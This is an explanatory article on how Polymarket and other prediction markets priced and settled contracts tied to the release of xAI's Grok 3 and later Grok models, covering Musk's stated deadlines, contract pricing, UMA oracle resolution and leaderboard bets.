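# Polymarket markets on the release date of xAI's Grok 3

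## Musk's timeline for Grok 3 and how a Polymarket contract works

Grok 3 is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and then answers questions and writes on request. It was made by xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk launched in July 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the company's stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". A more practical aim was to compete with OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker that Musk had co-founded and then left. xAI uses the name Grok for both its models and the chatbot that runs on them. In the summer of 2024, only paying subscribers to X, Musk's social network, could use the chatbot. In July 2024, Musk said that Grok 3 would arrive at the end of the year. xAI launched it on 17 February 2025, about seven weeks late.

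Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people trade contracts on future events. Each contract is a yes-or-no question. Winning shares pay $1 each, and losing shares pay nothing. According to Dubach's *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, the site has run since 2021 as an exchange on Polygon, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly), and it settles trades in USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar. Its contracts on the release date of Grok 3 let people bet on whether Musk would keep to his schedule.

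### What Musk said in 2024

On 1 July 2024 Musk wrote on X, "Grok 3 end of year after training on 100k H100s", and added that it "should be really something special". Neowin's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 due in August* (2024) reproduced the post in full. The H100 is an Nvidia processor for training AI models, and 100,000 of them would make a larger cluster than any other company had. Musk did not qualify the date, but he also did not write "release" or any other verb for what would happen by then, and he left open whether a test version for some users would count. Reporters took him to mean that the model would be out by the end of the year, which is the natural reading.

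Musk went further three weeks later, on 22 July, when he announced that training had begun at about 4:20 that morning on xAI's new cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. He wrote that the cluster gave xAI a big edge in producing "the world's most powerful AI by every metric by December this year" (Dataconomy, 2024). This sounds more confident than anything else he said about the model in 2024, but the post doesn't name a model or promise a release. The Decoder's *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (2024) describes it as "likely" a reference to Grok 3, and Digital Trends' *Musk promises to deliver 'the world's most powerful AI'* (2024) as "presumably" one. Even if xAI had such a model by December, it could wait until spring to release it.

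Musk hedged when he spoke of a release. "We're hoping to release Grok-3 by December," he told the podcaster Jordan Peterson, also in July (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*). He was even less definite in his next interview, a long conversation that the podcaster Lex Fridman posted on Friday 2 August (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*). Most of the episode concerned Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and the part on xAI lasts a little over two minutes in Fridman's published outline. Musk said in that part that Grok 3 would "hopefully" be available in 2024, "if we're lucky". Asked whether he hoped it would be state of the art, he said that was the goal and added, "We may fail at this goal."

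Within about a month, Musk had presented the same target as a definite date, a boast, a hope and a matter of luck. Someone who read only his posts on X would have thought the deadline much firmer than someone who listened to the interviews.

Musk's later posts bearing on the schedule contain no date. On 21 September he wrote that Grok 3 was training with ten times the computing power of Grok 2, soon to be twenty times. That left 101 days before the deadline to finish the training, adjust and test the model, and release it. In mid-December, with two weeks to go, he wrote that Grok 3 "will be a major leap forward". He announced the completion of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, only after the deadline had passed. *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, published by Tom's Hardware, covered that post.

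The hardware gave another reason for doubt. Musk's post of 22 July described 100,000 H100s on a single network, but on 2 September he announced that xAI had brought the Memphis machine, "our Colossus 100k H100 training cluster", online that weekend. The two posts are compatible if training started in July on part of the cluster, but in that case the full cluster was available for only the last four months of 2024. However, xAI had shown that it could move very fast. It had built the cluster in 122 days by Musk's count, on a site that it had selected only in June by Hetzner's account.

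Grok 2 was the nearest precedent. In March 2024 Musk said it was in training and "should exceed current AI on all metrics", as The Siasat Daily reported in *AI chatbot 'Grok 2' now in training, will exceed all expectations*. He later said nearly the same of Grok 3. By early July he had moved Grok 2's release to August, which The Decoder counted as a delay from May. He suggested that this was partly because it took so long to remove other language models' output from the training data. The delay may have been shorter than three months, because Musk had said in April that he expected xAI to have *trained* the model by May, and release comes some time after training. In the same interview, covered in KSL's *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human*, he was already complaining of a shortage of chips.

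Grok 2 came out in August as a beta (a test version) for X's paying subscribers, so Musk's revised date "kind of" held, according to Neowin's *Elon Musk's xAI releases a beta version of Grok-2 and Grok-2 mini*. The beta came four to five months after Musk's late-March post that Grok 2 was "in training now". Counting the same interval from his September post about Grok 3 gives a date between late January and late February 2025, after the deadline. This estimate is crude, since neither post shows how far the training had got, but anyone could have made it in the autumn of 2024.

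Musk's wider record also gave traders reason to think that the end of 2024 was optimistic, even without inside knowledge of xAI. Fortune (2024) noted that April that his forecasts are often premature, especially for products he is trying to sell, and gave self-driving Teslas as an example. It was harder to judge how optimistic the date was, and people trading a contract have to express that judgment as a number.

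### How a contract turns a deadline into a price

In a contract on whether Grok 3 will be publicly available by 31 December, a Yes share would pay $1 if it is and nothing if it is not. A No share would do the reverse. One of the two must win, so a Yes and a No together are always worth $1, and the exchange creates shares in pairs. If one trader offers 60 cents for a Yes and another offers 40 cents for a No, the exchange takes the combined dollar and gives each of them a share. Polymarket, which does not set the odds or take a side in the trade, uses these same numbers to explain how a new contract gets its first price.

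After that, shares trade through an order book, a list of open offers to buy and sell. The bid is the highest price anyone will pay, the ask is the lowest price anyone will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. If the best bid for Yes is 34 cents and the best ask is 40, the site displays the midpoint, 37. When the spread exceeds 10 cents, the site displays the price of the last trade instead, according to Polymarket's documentation. A holder can sell at the bid at any time without waiting for the outcome.

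Suppose a No share costs 80 cents. If the model is late, the buyer gets $1 back, a gain of 20 cents, or 25%. Otherwise, the buyer loses all 80 cents. If the chance of lateness is *q*, a No share is worth *q* dollars on average, and the expected profit is *q* − 0.80. The buyer breaks even on average when *q* is 80%, gains 10 cents a share when it is 90%, and loses 10 cents a share when it is 70%.

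That is why one can read the price as a probability. If No trades at 80 cents, people who think a late release is 90% likely will buy it, which pushes its price up. People who think a late release is only 70% likely will buy Yes at 20 cents, because to them it is worth 30, and their buying pushes the price of No down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so one rich and confident trader can outweigh many poor ones.

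Polymarket tells its users flatly that prices are probabilities. They are approximations, and several things spoil them.

The spread is one. In the example above, a buyer of Yes pays 40 cents, not the displayed 37, and so needs to believe that the chance is above 40%. A buyer of No has to match the 34-cent bid for Yes, which costs 66 cents, and so needs to believe that the chance of Yes is below 34%. Anyone whose estimate falls in between has no reason to trade at those prices, so the displayed 37% effectively means a range from 34% to 40%. When there are few traders, the spread widens and a single large order can move the price a long way. Once the spread passes 10 cents, the displayed price may come from a trade made before the latest news. Dubach argues more generally that the more it costs to act on information, the less of that information the price reflects. The study's data come from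 early 2026, so they cannot show how well the Grok 3 contracts traded.

Fees also raise the break-even point. A one-cent fee on an 80-cent contract would raise it to 81%. As of February 2026, Polymarket charged both sides of a trade a base fee of zero and warned that this could change. If the same terms applied in 2024 and early 2025, fees mattered little for the Grok 3 markets.

The wait for payment mattered more. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, 80 cents would grow to 82 in six months, so buying No at 80 cents six months before the deadline makes sense only if the chance of lateness is above 82%. The effect is most misleading near the extremes. Even if everybody knew that the model would be late, nobody who cared about interest would pay more than about 97.5 cents for No with six months to run. Yes would still be priced at two or three cents, which a casual reader would take for a small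 chance of an on-time launch. Holders of Yes may also have a shorter wait, because they can collect soon after an early release, while holders of No must wait until the deadline has passed.

### How the UMA oracle settles a contract

A program on a blockchain can pay out winning shares, but it cannot find out on its own whether xAI has released a model. Somebody must supply that fact through a system called an oracle. Polymarket uses an oracle from UMA, a project whose token holders make the final decision in disputes. The oracle is called "optimistic" because an answer stands unless somebody objects.

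Polymarket's *How Do Markets Resolve?* describes roughly the procedure in use at the time of the Grok 3 contracts. A user proposes an outcome, Yes or No, and puts down a bond, usually $750. Anyone may challenge the proposal within two hours. If nobody does, the outcome becomes final, even if someone objects later, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward of about $5. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond. These amounts are meant to discourage guesses, since risking $750 to earn $5 makes sense only for someone at least 99.3% sure of being right.

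To object, a challenger puts down a bond of the same size. A first challenge cancels the proposal and starts a second round, with a new proposal and a new chance to dispute it. Only a second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders, who vote after a debate of 24 to 48 hours in which both sides can post evidence. The vote takes about two days. Polymarket now says that an undisputed contract settles about two hours after the proposal and a disputed one in four to six days. Trading stops at resolution, and each winning share can be redeemed for $1.

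In August 2025, after Grok 3's release, UMA passed a proposal to let only approved addresses propose outcomes, as The Block reported in *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Anyone can still dispute a proposal. Before the change, people could propose outcomes long before there was anything to settle, because UMA's system opens a request for an answer when Polymarket creates a contract, as UMA explains in *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025). Enforcement began on 5 September, and in a first-month comparison wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). Polymarket still writes in its documentation that anyone can propose, which was true in the winter of 2024–25. Under UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, a proposer now needs a track record that includes at least five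 proposals in the past six months.

Proposers and voters must both apply the resolution rules that Polymarket publishes with each contract. The rules specify the sources that decide the outcome, the end date and how to treat doubtful cases, and they override the short question in the title. If something unforeseen happens after trading begins, Polymarket can add a clarification, but the clarification can't change the basic intent of the question. In a release-date contract, the definition of "released" can matter as much as the date. xAI released Grok 2 in August 2024, as Musk had said it would, but only as a beta for paying X subscribers. A contract that required a release to the general public could have resolved No on that launch, while one that accepted any release to users would have resolved Yes.

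## The Grok 3 contracts and their prices before and after the deadline

No title, volume or price has been found for a Polymarket contract on Grok 3's release date, so it is unconfirmed that one existed. Polymarket did have a contract on whether the code editor Cursor would integrate Grok 3 by 31 March 2025. It drew 192 traders and $29,000 in volume, the total value of trades over a contract's life, according to Struct's *Will Cursor support Grok 3 before April*, a page in a public database of Polymarket trades. Polymarket also had a contract on the release date of the next model, Grok 4, with $180,000 in volume according to Struct's *Grok 4 released by September 30*, so a similar one for Grok 3 would not be surprising. Struct's *Grok Markets* doesn't list one, but this is weak evidence that none existed, because the page shows the contracts that were open in April 2026.

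Estimates of how traders viewed Musk's date therefore rely on less direct evidence. Some of it is calculated from the predictable way a deadline contract's price moves while nothing happens. The rest comes from contracts on whether a Grok model would rank first among the world's language models.

### Why the price falls while nothing happens

Suppose that xAI had a 5% chance of launching Grok 3 each week, regardless of what happened in earlier weeks. The chance of no launch is then 95% for one week and 0.95 × 0.95 for two. xAI misses the deadline only if it doesn't launch in any of the remaining weeks, so with a weekly chance *h* and *n* weeks left, the chance of making the deadline is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

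The table starts on 13 August 2024, twenty weeks before the end of the year. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists that date in its calendar as the day xAI released Grok 2. The table is illustrative and does not record the history of any market.

| Weeks left | Date in 2024 | Chance of making the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 August | 64% |
| 10 | 22 October | 40% |
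| 4 | 3 December | 19% |
| 1 | 24 December | 5% |

In this example, a Yes share falls from 64 cents to 5 even though nothing goes wrong at xAI, the weekly chance of a launch stays the same, and nobody learns anything new. The price also falls faster over time, losing about 2 cents in the first week without a launch and almost 5 in the week before Christmas Eve.

Buying No and waiting earns nothing on average. With 20 weeks left, a Yes share has a 95% chance of slipping from 64 cents to 62 over the next week and a 5% chance of jumping to $1. The average of the two is 64 cents, which is what the share already costs. A drop in the price of a deadline contract is therefore news about the product only if it is faster or slower than the passage of time alone would cause.

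Real traders don't know the weekly chance of a launch, and they revise their estimate as weeks pass without one. For example, a trader in mid-August might think the weekly chance is equally likely to be 8%, because the project is going well, or 2%, because it is in trouble. Yes would then be worth 57 cents to them. Ten weeks without a launch are almost twice as likely if the project is in trouble, so by 22 October the trader should be about 65% sure that it is, and should value Yes at 32 cents. A trader who still thought the two possibilities equally likely would value Yes at 37 cents.

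A constant weekly chance of release is also the wrong assumption for a product with a target date. xAI had to finish pre-training before it could launch Grok 3, and Musk announced that it had done so only after the deadline. In the autumn, a trader might reasonably have put the chance of release at almost zero until December and about 12% a week from then on. A Yes share would have been worth 40 cents to that trader throughout the autumn and 12 cents by Christmas Eve. A price that stayed flat for months would therefore not have meant that traders were inattentive.

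When a site offers contracts with several deadlines for the same model, those with later deadlines cost more. If the 5% weekly chance still held on 31 December, a contract for the end of January would be worth about 20 cents and one for the end of February about 35, even as the year-end contract expired worthless. Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, offered a similar series in *When will xAI release Grok 4?*, with odds from 1% for a release before April 2025 to 98% for one before April 2026.

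A later real-money contract on Polymarket, "Grok 5 released by June 30, 2026?", was listed at 10% on Struct on 27 April 2026, 64 days before the deadline. With 27 days left it stood at 6%, according to *Grok 5 released by December 31?*, a page on the prediction-market tracker ClearMarket. If the daily chance of release implied by the 10% price had stayed constant, the price would have fallen to 4.3% by then. Traders may have thought that the launch was getting closer, but only $281 had changed hands in the previous 24 hours, so a difference of less than two cents could easily be noise.

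### Betting on rank instead of release

Polymarket's leaderboard contracts paid out based on whose model ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The contract closest to Musk's deadline was on whether a Grok model would have the highest score at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2024. It drew 545 traders and $203,000 in volume, according to Struct's *Will Grok have the top AI model on December 31*.

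Grok 2 was unlikely to win the leaderboard contract for xAI. When Good Judgment Open opened its own question on xAI's future rank, *Among the best (highest ranked) large language model (LLM) of each organization* (2024) noted that xAI ranked third among organizations on 8 October with its August model. To overtake two rivals in under three months, xAI almost certainly needed a new model, which connects the leaderboard contract to Grok 3's release date.

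The leaderboard contract is only loosely connected to Grok 3's release date. If xAI had launched Grok 3 on the evening of 31 December, it would have met Musk's deadline but missed the noon check of the leaderboard. A launch a day or two earlier might also have been too late, since a model needs votes before it can have a score. The rules also required only the top score, not a public release, so an unreleased test version could in principle have won if Chatbot Arena had listed it.

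In the last trades that Struct lists, Yes shares cost 0.1 or 0.2 cents. The 25 trades are undated and total about $35, an average of $1.40 each, compared with $44 over the contract's life. Most of the money changed hands earlier, at prices that these trades don't show. Someone who sells 1,000 Yes shares for a dollar is probably closing a losing position, and the buyer is making a long-shot bet. By then the contract's price provided almost no information beyond what was visible on the leaderboard.

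Kalshi, an American competitor of Polymarket, also filed for a contract on Grok 3's ranking in December 2024. The filing shows that Kalshi expected people to want to trade on the model. It doesn't show that Kalshi expected a December release, because a ranking contract can attract traders whether the launch is early or late.

### The deadline passes

xAI had still not released Grok 3 by 2 January 2025. Code on the company's website referred to a "Grok 2.5", which suggested that users might get an intermediate model first. This made a January release of Grok 3 seem slightly less likely, because a company about to launch its flagship model has little reason to release a stopgap.

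The release of a Grok 2.5 probably wouldn't have been enough to win a bet on Grok 3 either. Polymarket's later contract on Grok 4 excluded "products labeled as Grok 3.5 or similar", and equivalent wording in the Grok 3 contract would have excluded Grok 2.5.

Musk's record of premature forecasts was one reason to doubt that Grok 3 would be released on time. Another was that other laboratories were also late with new models. One missed deadline can't separate the effect of Musk's optimism from the ordinary difficulty of finishing a large model on time. The distinction hardly mattered to traders, since both were reasons to buy No, but it matters more to anyone who wants to draw conclusions about his other companies.

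Coverage of the launch did not focus mainly on the missed date. International Business Times' *Grok 3 Goes Live* was mostly about the model's features and its rivalry with ChatGPT and Gemini, and mentioned in passing that the model had been due in 2024 and was late.

### What a price of 1% meant in January

Polymarket's next leaderboard check was on 31 January. The xAI contract for that date drew 652 traders and $125,000, according to Struct, which was more traders but less money than the December contract. Akim Mousterou posted the 3 January prices on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Google's Gemini stood at 83%, ChatGPT at 13% and Grok at 1%. Mousterou thought traders favored established American companies, but complained mainly that traders neglected Chinese laboratories.

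The 1% covers both xAI releasing Grok 3 by the end of January and the model then beating everyone else's, so it isn't the chance of release alone. If Grok 2 had no hope of winning and an unreleased version didn't count, the chance of winning was the chance of release multiplied by the chance of ranking first once released. The 1% could therefore reflect a 10% chance of release and a 10% chance of first place, or a 2% chance of release and a 50% chance of first place.

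Two people who would pay one cent for the same share can have very different opinions of xAI. Someone who believes 10% and 10% thinks the model could conceivably arrive in January but would probably disappoint. Someone who believes 2% and 50% thinks it will almost certainly be late and may well be the best in the world.

The tiebreak rule slightly disadvantaged xAI. If two companies tied for the top score, the one whose name came first alphabetically won, so xAI would lose a tie with Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. A tie was a real possibility, since Google and OpenAI shared first place when Manifold's *What organization will top the LLM* (2025) opened.

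The same Manifold page quotes another Polymarket price that narrows the range a little. About a week into January, Polymarket gave xAI a 12% chance of ranking first at the *end* of 2025, behind Google at 36% and OpenAI at 33%. The page links that 12% to the expected arrival of Grok 3. A further delay to the model would matter much less by December 2025, so the 12% mostly reflected how good traders expected xAI's models to be, including any that followed Grok 3.

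If traders gave Grok 3 the same 12% chance of first place after a January release, the price of 1% implied a chance of release of about 8%. The true figure was probably lower, because a new model is most likely to lead a ranking just after launch, before competitors respond. If its chance of first place was 50%, the implied chance of release was 2%. Because of rounding, a displayed 1% can stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which widens the range for a January release to between 1% and about 12%. The market therefore probably didn't expect Grok 3 in January. The price is too imprecise for a more exact estimate, and it can't be used to infer the odds that traders had given the December deadline in the summer or autumn.

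By the end of the January contract, Yes was down to 0.1 or 0.2 cents again. Struct's list includes two trades from that point, in which one trader bought 1,943 No shares at 99.9 cents, for about $1,941, and another bought 1,943 Yes shares at 0.1 cents, for $1.94. The No buyer stood to gain $1.94, a return of 0.1%, which the same money would earn elsewhere in about a week at 5% annual interest. The trade therefore made sense only in the last days of the contract, when a launch was very unlikely to come in time to change the leaderboard.

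Later events suggest that Grok 3 was a strong model released late rather than a mediocre one. Blockchain News' *Grok-3 Leads AI Market with 74% Prediction Market Confidence* (2025) reported that after the February launch, the odds on Kalshi that Grok would be the top AI that month rose by 50 percentage points to 74%. The jump reflects both the end of doubt about timing and the first benchmark results, which came with the launch. Orrery's *Will xAI have the top AI model on February 28?* reports that xAI won Polymarket's leaderboard contract for that date. A trader who had bought Yes for January because Grok 3 would be the best model was right about the model but lost the bet because it launched in February.

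## The February 2025 launch and how the markets resolved

Musk unveiled Grok 3 in a livestream on Monday 17 February 2025, 48 days after the deadline he had set. Some users got access days or weeks before others, so people could reasonably disagree about which stage of the rollout was the release. That disagreement could have changed a contract's outcome only if its deadline fell within a few days in February.

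### A launch in stages

Gulf News' *Elon Musk's xAI says 'world's smartest' Grok 3 available for free* reports that Musk said in the livestream that pre-training ended in early January. Finishing training did not guarantee that a late model would be released. *xAI's next-gen Grok model didn't arrive on time, adding to a trend* (2025) pointed out that the AI company Anthropic had announced Claude 3.5 Opus for the end of 2024 and then removed every mention of it from its developer documentation. Anthropic had reportedly finished training the model and decided that a release didn't make economic sense.

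On 13 February Musk told the World Government Summit in Dubai by video link that Grok 3 would be out in a matter of weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI's 'Scary Smart' Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Musk claims Grok 3 is 'outperforming' rivals, with full release imminent* (2025) cites Reuters for a narrower estimate of two or three weeks, which would have meant a release between 27 February and 6 March. xAI launched the model on 17 February, four days after the speech and earlier than Musk had predicted.

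Musk beat the estimate partly by launching an unfinished product. According to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025), he told viewers, "This is kind of a beta," and suggested that anyone who wanted a more polished version should perhaps wait a week. xAI had pulled a planned voice mode because it was "still a little patchy". The reasoning version, which works through problems at length before answering, was in beta and still in training. A company can often meet a launch date by leaving features out, and traders have to allow for that.

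Accounts differ on who could use the model first. The technology site Thurrott reported the day after the livestream that Grok 3 would be available at launch only to subscribers to Premium+, X's top plan. In its 19 February announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI also listed subscribers to the cheaper Premium plan and said it was extending the model to all Grok users, with usage limits. Both can be right if xAI added Premium subscribers in the two days between the livestream and the announcement. Gulf News, however, described the model as exclusive to Premium+ until it became free.

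Around 20 February, xAI announced that everyone could use Grok 3 free "until our servers melt", and Musk wrote that the offer was "for a short time". Paying users kept higher limits and got new features early. Engadget's *xAI's Grok 3 is available for free to everyone* (2025) put the price of Premium+ at $40 a month by then. The hour of the announcement is uncertain. ExtraOrdinal Daily's *From Trading to Coding* (2025) reproduces xAI's post with a time stamp of 2:25 AM on 20 February but no time zone. Polymarket sets its deadlines in New York time. If the stamp is in Universal Time, the post went up at 9:25 PM on 19 February in New York.

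Software developers waited much longer, until April, for an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. xAI had promised one "in the coming weeks". Epoch AI's *Grok 3*, an entry in that research group's database of models, gives 9 April 2025 as the release date of Grok 3 itself. By that date the model was 99 days late, more than twice its delay at the time of the livestream.

### Which stage counted as the release

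The rules and price of a Grok 3 release-date contract are both hard to find, so the best available guide to the rules is Polymarket's later contract on Grok 4, which had a deadline of 30 September 2025. Its rules, preserved by Struct, required the model to be "launched and publicly accessible". An open beta or open rolling waitlist counted, but a closed beta or any other private access did not. These rules did not yet exist in the winter of 2024–25, and Polymarket may have worded an earlier contract differently.

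The rules for Grok 4 require that *Anthropic* publicly announce its release, although xAI makes it. Polymarket probably copied the sentence from a contract on an Anthropic model without changing the name. If it reused wording across companies, it may well have used similar wording for Grok 3. The mistake also shows that traders don't read rules completely literally, because by the end they were paying more than 99 cents for Yes, an outcome the literal wording made almost impossible.

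The table applies the Grok 4 rules to each stage of the Grok 3 launch.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Would it meet the Grok 4 rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | xAI finishes pre-training | No, because the public has no access |
| 13 February | Musk says release is weeks away | No, because a forecast is not a release |
| 17 February | Livestream; first subscribers get access | Probably |
| 19 February | xAI lists two subscriber plans and begins extending access to all | Very probably |
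| 20 February | Free access for everyone | Yes |
| 9 April | Release date in Epoch AI's database | Yes, but an earlier stage already had |

Whether 17 February counts as the release date is debatable. One argument for counting it is that anyone willing to pay could subscribe, whereas in a closed beta the company picks the testers. Another is that xAI announced the model in a public livestream, which is about as clear an announcement as a company can make.

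One argument against counting the launch as a release is that xAI wrote two days later that the rollout would continue "in the coming days", so a person who subscribed on launch night may not have got the model at once. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *Go Grok Yourself* (2025) that xAI had released the model when it was available to only a small group. The vast majority of respondents to a poll he ran on X had not used it, but this is weak evidence about access because people who had access may not have tried the model.

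Polymarket's and Kalshi's later rules support the broader reading. Polymarket's rules for a contract on xAI's online encyclopedia, in Struct's *Grokipedia released by December 31*, allow free or paid access but exclude closed betas and invitation-only groups. Kalshi's rules for Grok 5, in ClearMarket's *Will xAI release Grok 5 by December 31, 2025?*, accept even an expensive subscription tier as long as the model is out of closed beta. If a Grok 3 contract had similar rules, the subscriber launch on 17 February would have counted as a release.

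AI companies have not always defined "release" so broadly. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI did not, for various purposes, count a model as released if it was available only on its $200-a-month plan. He raised this because xAI had launched Grok 3 without a model card, the developer's description of a model and its testing. A company may want to call a product released in its marketing but unreleased under its safety commitments, so its own use of the word is a poor guide for settling bets.

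### Outcomes that follow from the dates

A contract with a deadline of 31 December 2024 had to resolve No under any definition of a release. According to Musk, pre-training was still running, so xAI had no completed base model to give even to private testers. The dispute over subscribers and free users is about events seven weeks later.

The same holds for any other deadline before 17 February. A contract that required public access to the chatbot had to resolve Yes if its deadline was 20 February or later. Whether a contract counted the subscriber launch or required free access therefore matters only for deadlines on 17, 18 or 19 February. Most of Polymarket's archived contracts on xAI products have deadlines on the last day of a month, and such contracts would have resolved No for January and Yes for February and March. Only a contract that required an API would have resolved differently,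 and none of the Polymarket release rules described here require one.

All of this is deduction. There is no known public record of how a Grok 3 release-date contract resolved or of a dispute over one.

The missing API probably mattered for the Cursor contract, which had a deadline of 31 March. An announcement by Cursor that it would add the model would have been enough for Yes to win, but third-party plugins did not count. Epoch AI's April date is nine days after the deadline. In the latest trades that Struct lists, No cost between 99.7 and 99.9 cents, which strongly implies that the contract resolved No. Someone who bought Yes after the livestream, assuming that a launched model would soon be available everywhere, would have lost for a reason that had little to do with the launch date.

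### The dispute over Polymarket's own launch

Later in 2025, traders did fight over whether a limited launch counted, in a market about Polymarket itself. They had bet more than $59 million on whether the company would open its US platform before the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). In November the company quietly let in a small group of testers. Some traders argued that the platform was now "live", as the contract required, and others disagreed. The question went to a blockchain vote in the first week of December.

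Traders on both sides could agree that real users were on the platform and that most Americans could not join them. The outcome depended on whether "live" meant that the platform was operating or that the public could access it.

The Grok 4 rules would have settled most of this in advance, since access limited to a small group of selected testers is a closed beta. Grok 3 was a much easier case than Polymarket's US platform, because xAI announced it publicly and sold access to anyone. But a contract based only on whether Grok 3 was "released" by 18 February could have produced a similar argument, with one side citing the livestream and the paying users, and the other quoting Musk's "kind of a beta" and xAI's description of the model as "an early preview".

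### The February leaderboard contract

One Grok 3 bet with a recorded result was Polymarket's contract on whether xAI would have the top-ranked model at the end of February. Its volume reached $1.3 million, more than ten times that of the January contract. As in December, the result depended on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at noon, this time on 28 February, using raw scores with "style control" switched off. That setting adjusts for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer better. If the leaderboard was offline at noon, the contract would stay open until the site came back.

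This contract left little room for dispute compared with a release-date contract, because its outcome depended on one column of numbers at one moment rather than on whether a beta counted as a release. Orrery records the Yes resolution for xAI and shows no sign of a dispute, but its archive is too incomplete to rule one out.

xAI had also avoided the wait for votes that can trip up a new model. An early version of Grok 3 had already competed on Chatbot Arena under the codename "chocolate", and xAI could announce a score of 1402 and first place along with the model. Visitors to the site may thus have used Grok 3 before they could know what it was. Under the Grok 4 rules that would not have been a release, since xAI had not announced it as public access to Grok 3.

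After the launch, with less than two weeks to go, Google stood at 1.3% and Anthropic at 4%. Mowshowitz thought Google should have been the higher of the two. Google could plausibly overtake Grok by upgrading Gemini, so he thought 1.3% was far too low. Anthropic's Claude tended to do poorly on Chatbot Arena however good it was, and Anthropic probably wouldn't submit a new model for testing before release, so its score would come late. Both contracts lost, but this doesn't show that he was wrong about Google. If Google had a 5% chance, a share at 1.3 cents was worth buying even though it would lose 19 times out of 20.

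He suspected that the leaderboard also explained the hurried launch, and that Musk wanted to claim first place before OpenAI released its next models, the full version of o3 and GPT-4.5. Musk had little time, since OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, one day before Polymarket's check. That was also the earliest date for Grok 3 under the estimate of two or three weeks reported from Dubai. If the guess about Musk's motive is right, competition can lead a company to release a model earlier as well as to promise one too early.

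### Late, but better than expected

Before the launch, Mowshowitz presumed that Grok 3 would not live up to Musk's hype, and he fixed the paragraph saying so on 16 February so that he couldn't revise it later. After the launch, he still thought it fell short of Musk's promises, but it "very clearly" exceeded his own expectations and, he wrote, those of the market. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, tested it for about two hours and placed it near OpenAI's best available models. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* judged that it led on some important benchmarks, but only among models that people could already use, as better ones were known to be on the way.

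Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that Grok 3 "came in right at expectations". Mowshowitz suspected that many people had revised their memories of what they expected once they saw the result. His own forecast is harder to doubt because he wrote it down beforehand.

His claim about the market is less secure. Grok's price on Kalshi was about 24% before it jumped at the launch. If traders saw a 50% chance that Grok 3 would launch in time, that price implied roughly a 50% chance that it would take first place once it was out. Much of the jump would then have come from the launch removing doubt about the timing.

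## How markets priced Musk's later deadlines

Traders probably thought a January 2025 launch of Grok 3 unlikely, and they were right. But one launch isn't enough to tell whether traders discount Musk's dates by the right amount. Polymarket has since run contracts on several later Grok models and on Tesla's robotaxi service, for which Musk also set a deadline. No contract on Grok 3.5 is known.

The table gives the earliest known price from before each deadline. A blank cell means that no figure is known.

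| Contract and deadline | Target announced | Price and date | Volume | Release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxi, 30 June 2025 | June 2025 | 2%, 30 June 2025 | $7.2 million | June 2025, invited riders only | No |
| Grok 4, 30 September 2025 | | | $180,000 | By 10 July 2025 | Yes |
| Grok 4, 31 December 2025 | | | $64,000 | By 10 July 2025 | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, 31 December 2025 | | | $153,000 | February to April 2026 | No |
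| Grok 4.20, 15 January 2026 | | | $123,000 | February to April 2026 | No |
| Grok 4.20, 31 January 2026 | | | $164,000 | February to April 2026 | No |
| Grok 4.20, 20 April 2026 | | 96%, about 1 February 2026 | $77,000 | February to April 2026 | Yes |
| Grok 5, 31 December 2025 | | 0.2%, about the end of 2025 | $109,000 | None by early December 2026 | No |
| Grok 5, 31 March 2026 | Early 2026 | 6%, about the end of 2025 | $107,000 | None by early December 2026 | No |
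| Grok 5, 30 June 2026 | | 10%, 27 April 2026 | $54,000 by 3 June | None by early December 2026 | No |
| Grok 4.4 or successor, 15 June 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | 4%, 10 June 2026 | $7,000 by 14 June | 8 July 2026 | No |
| Grok 4.4 or successor, 30 June 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | 13%, 10 June 2026 | $13,000 by 14 June | 8 July 2026 | No |
| Grok 4.4 or successor, 31 July 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | 67%, 10 June 2026 | $1,000 by 14 June | 8 July 2026 | Yes |

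### The robotaxi and Grok 4

In January 2025 Musk said Tesla would launch its driverless taxis in June, and by the end of that month nearly a dozen were carrying passengers in Austin, Texas. *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that Yes shares in Polymarket's market on a June launch had nevertheless fallen to 2% by 30 June. The market's rules excluded "invite-only testers", and only invited riders could hail a car. One account had spent roughly $50,000 on 420,000 Yes shares, at about 12 cents each, and would have lost 86% of that by selling.

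Musk was on time in a basic sense, as Hetzner acknowledged, but with a smaller service than the contract required. Someone who saw only the price would have concluded that he was late again. A low price on one of Musk's dates can therefore reflect doubt about how many people will get the product as well as when. Traders didn't expect Tesla to open the service to everyone soon afterwards either. They put the chance of a qualifying launch in July at less than one in three.

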